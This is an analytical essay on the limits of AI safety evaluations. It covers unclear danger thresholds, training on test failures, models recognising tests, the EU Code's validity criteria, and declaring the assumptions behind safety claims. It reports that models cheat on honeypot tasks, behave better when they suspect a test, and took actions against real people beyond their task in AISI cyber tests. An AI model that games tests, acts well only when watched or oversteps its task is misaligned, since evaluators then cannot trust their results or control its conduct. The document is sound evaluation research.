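The evidence on Mythos 5.2 shows how hard the second question can be to answer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the model's system card about teams that worked with it on demanding scientific scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The model overestimated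 how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. But the teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which wasn't necessarily the model's fault. This is a sign of imperfect elicitation, so a team with better software might have done better.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but asks what higher score would have reached it. This is a fair complaint, because if nobody has said in advance which score counts as dangerous, each model can be slightly better than the last and still be judged to fall slightly short. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

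On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated instead of human.

Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that the model is below the threshold. Simulated people may be easier or harder to manipulate than real ones. Anthropic could also have seen before the run that the targets were not human. A developer should decide in advance how it will respond to an inconclusive result, such as by running a test with human volunteers or strengthening safeguards until that test is finished. Otherwise, a test that becomes uninformative once models score highly will never trigger the threshold it was built for.

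### When failures on a safety test guide training

Unsafe models can pass behaviour tests. Suppose a supplier tests models on a set of scenarios in which an agent faces a locked record and an impatient user, and a model passes if it respects the lock in every scenario. Suppose 95% of models that are safe in real use pass, as do 30% of unsafe ones. Out of 200 models, half of them safe, 95 safe models and 30 unsafe ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 95/125, or 76%.

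Now suppose that the supplier trains on the scenarios its models fail, until 90 of the 100 unsafe models pass. They may have learned to respect these particular locks without learning to respect locks in general. A pass then moves the odds only to 95/185, or 51%. The overall pass rate has risen from about 63% to about 93%, so the models look much safer, while the test has lost nearly all its value as evidence. (A failure is still a warning. Of the 15 models that fail, 10 are unsafe.)

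A supplier can weaken the safety test through adaptive reuse, even without training on it. If it makes five versions of a model and releases the first that passes, an unsafe design gets five chances. If each version has a 30% chance of passing and the results are independent, at least one passes 83% of the time. A safe design almost always passes, so a pass raises the probability that the design is safe only from 50% to about 55%.

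The case for training on the failures is strong all the same. A supplier that knows its model breaks into records, and leaves the fault alone to keep a test clean, is putting the measurement ahead of the patients. And the calculation above assumed that training changed no model from unsafe to safe, which is the very thing training is for. Suppose it makes 60 of the 100 unsafe models safe, or only 10 of them, and that those still unsafe pass the old test 90% of the time and a fresh one 30% of the time:

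| Unsafe models that training made safe | Pass rate on the old test | Safe among those that pass it | Pass rate on a fresh test | Safe among those that pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 94% | 81% | 82% | 93% |
| 10 of 100 | 93% | 56% | 66% | 79% |

In the top row, a model that passes the old test is more likely to be safe than one that passed before anyone trained on that test, so training on the failures was worthwhile. But the supplier can't tell from the old test which row applies, because the rows' pass rates differ by one point on that test and by 16 points on the fresh one.

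The fresh test needs different kinds of scenarios. If the supplier only changes the names in the old ones, the narrow lessons the models learned may carry over, and unsafe models will then pass far more than 30% of the time. As with tests of safeguards, the supplier should keep one whole type of temptation, such as a plainly broken lock, out of training.

Outsiders can't interpret a pass unless they know which tests the developer kept out of training. Developers don't seem to publish this routinely for safety tests, and even for ability tests the record can be wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had stated that the model trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. The model had actually trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The scores that Anthropic then reported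 came from a semi-private set on which the model had not trained. If developers stated whether they had trained on each safety test, a buyer could judge whether a pass is closer to the 76% case or the 51% one.

Developers also look for failures outside their fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits, in which auditors stress the model to expose problems. Once developers train on the failures that monitoring finds, though, those cases become development material too.

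### Recognising a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested even if its developers have never seen the test and the model has never trained on it. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. The hospital's scenario might contain three patients with invented names, a lock with an obvious flaw and a user with a suspiciously urgent deadline, whereas real wards are messier. A model trained on text about AI evaluations can detect the difference. Hiding the questions from developers, as in a sealed final test, does nothing to prevent evaluation awareness.

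Current models often notice that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, 300 runs would include only 12 in which the model wasn't suspicious, leaving evaluators few to compare with the rest.

Anthropic's figure for the same model is lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company obtained it. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews the transcript of each audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared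 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The effect could be large. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of runs, and in 43% of runs the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. If the runs were otherwise alike, the rate without suspicion would be 0.02/0.57, or 3.5%. The rate could be higher, because a strong temptation probably makes a scenario look more like a test, or lower, if suspicion sometimes leads a model to behave worse.

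Two experiments from November 2026 found effects in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes one of them, which used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

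This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But another observation in the same post supports the worry. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most tasks in a wider set of honeypots, yet it exploited flaws in a programming task that nobody had built as a trap. A low cheating rate on honeypots may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise them.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

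Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success rates substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. For example, a model that treats a task as a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would follow in ordinary work.

The two results may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test and revealed that it was about behaviour, which is close to naming the objective. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, evaluators should record both how often a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for. No standard correction will work, because a wrong guess about the purpose can make a safe model look unsafe, and a right guess can make an unsafe model look safe.

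The hospital could run its lock scenarios with no label, with the true purpose stated, and with a false purpose stated, such as a test of speed. If the assistant respects the lock equally often in all three cases, suspecting a test probably has little effect on its behavior. If the results differ widely, the hospital should give more weight to replays of pharmacists' real past sessions, similar to the replays OpenAI used for its forecasts.

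Evaluators shouldn't rely only on a model's written output to tell whether it suspects a test. If its reasoning stops mentioning tests, the model may no longer recognize them, or it may recognize them without writing that down. Anthropic's method examines internal activity partly for this reason. AISI also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

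### What the EU Code asks of an evaluation

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lists the Code among the regimes its compliance framework covers. Under the Code, developers should evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks, and the evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

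A result has internal validity if it is correct for the conditions of the test. A broken grader, a leaked answer key or too few scenarios would undermine this. A result has external validity if it is a good guide to what happens outside the test. It is reproducible if another team with the same materials, code and conditions would get consistent results. A result can be internally valid and reproducible but lack external validity. For example, a model that recognises the lock scenarios as tests every time could produce the same clean result in ten laboratories, with no fault in the grading, and still open locks on the wards.

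Making a test more realistic can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers would have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

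Precautions such as restricting an agent's internet access are necessary, but they could also affect the results. The agent may look less capable than an attacker's unrestricted agent, and the restrictions may reveal to it that it is being tested. Evaluators should therefore describe the controls alongside the score and, where they can, use development tasks to estimate the controls' effect.

### Declaring the assumptions

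Every claim that a test shows a model is safe to release depends on assumptions the test doesn't check. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish these assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

They identify three assumptions behind tests of an existing model. The evaluators must have thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm. Their test tasks must be necessary steps, so that a model which fails them can't do the real harm by another route. And the evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability. For the hospital's lock, the list might look like this:

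| Assumption | Possible justification | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The staff know every way to change a record | A list of all the assistant's tools and accounts, checked by an outside security expert | A shared folder from which the records system imports files |
| An assistant that fails the test locks can't open the real one | Test locks at least as weak as the real one | The assistant persuades a pharmacist to approve the entry |
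| The staff tried hard enough | Development scores that have levelled off; a second team that can't do better | A simple prompt that doubles the score |
| The assistant behaves the same when it suspects a test | Similar results under all three labels | Misconduct in real sessions but not in scenarios |
| Nobody trained the model on the behaviour scenarios | New scenarios that have never left the hospital | The supplier kept prompts from an earlier run |

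The last two rows concern behaviour and are additions to Barnett and Thiergart's three. The second row shows how easily a test can miss the real route, since an assistant that is bad with locks might be very good at persuading pharmacists.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their three assumptions when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators can ask experts what a malicious person would try, and give themselves more access to the model than that person would have. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify any of the three for an AI system that acts on its own. Such a system may find ways to cause harm that people have not considered, and evaluators have no natural standard, such as a human attacker's skill, for how much elicitation is enough.

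Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. A developer may plan to stop when a model shows a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability and appears early enough. If evaluators test a model each time its training compute doubles, and the dangerous ability needs just 50% more compute than the precursor, both could appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart found no method for predicting the size of this gap or for showing that it exists.

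They propose that regulation could stop development when tests reveal too much danger or when the developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. For high-risk systems, they want reviewers to be satisfied that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They would still run tests with doubtful assumptions, because finding a danger is useful, and object only to using those tests as an argument for safety.

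The most obvious practical objection follows from their own analysis. If nobody can justify the assumptions about systems that act on their own, the rule would halt the development of any system that regulators consider high-risk on those grounds. Some people would welcome that, but the rule would then amount to a decision to stop development, which developers could not change by improving their paperwork. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a very high probability without the track record needed to estimate it.

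Reviewers would have little time. Anthropic alone described three new generations of models between 1 September and early November 2026. Under such time pressure, developers could start copying standard justifications from one report to the next. Some details would also have to stay secret, because a full list of the ways a model might cause harm could help someone cause it. Barnett and Thiergart accept this exception, but the public would have to rely on the reviewers' judgement.

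Declaring assumptions is nevertheless practical, since one developer already does much of it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that its survey of possible threats is sufficient. Several claims are qualified, such as the claim that particular training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced serious hidden faults. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models' covert abilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

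Numbered claims also let readers see when a developer changes its assessment. After companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still chooses the claims and judges whether its evidence supports them, which is why Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to judge the evidence. A regulator could start by requiring the list of claims and an outside review, without the automatic halt. Reviewers would then at least know which assumptions to challenge, and a developer that released a model based on a doubtful assumption would have to do so openly.
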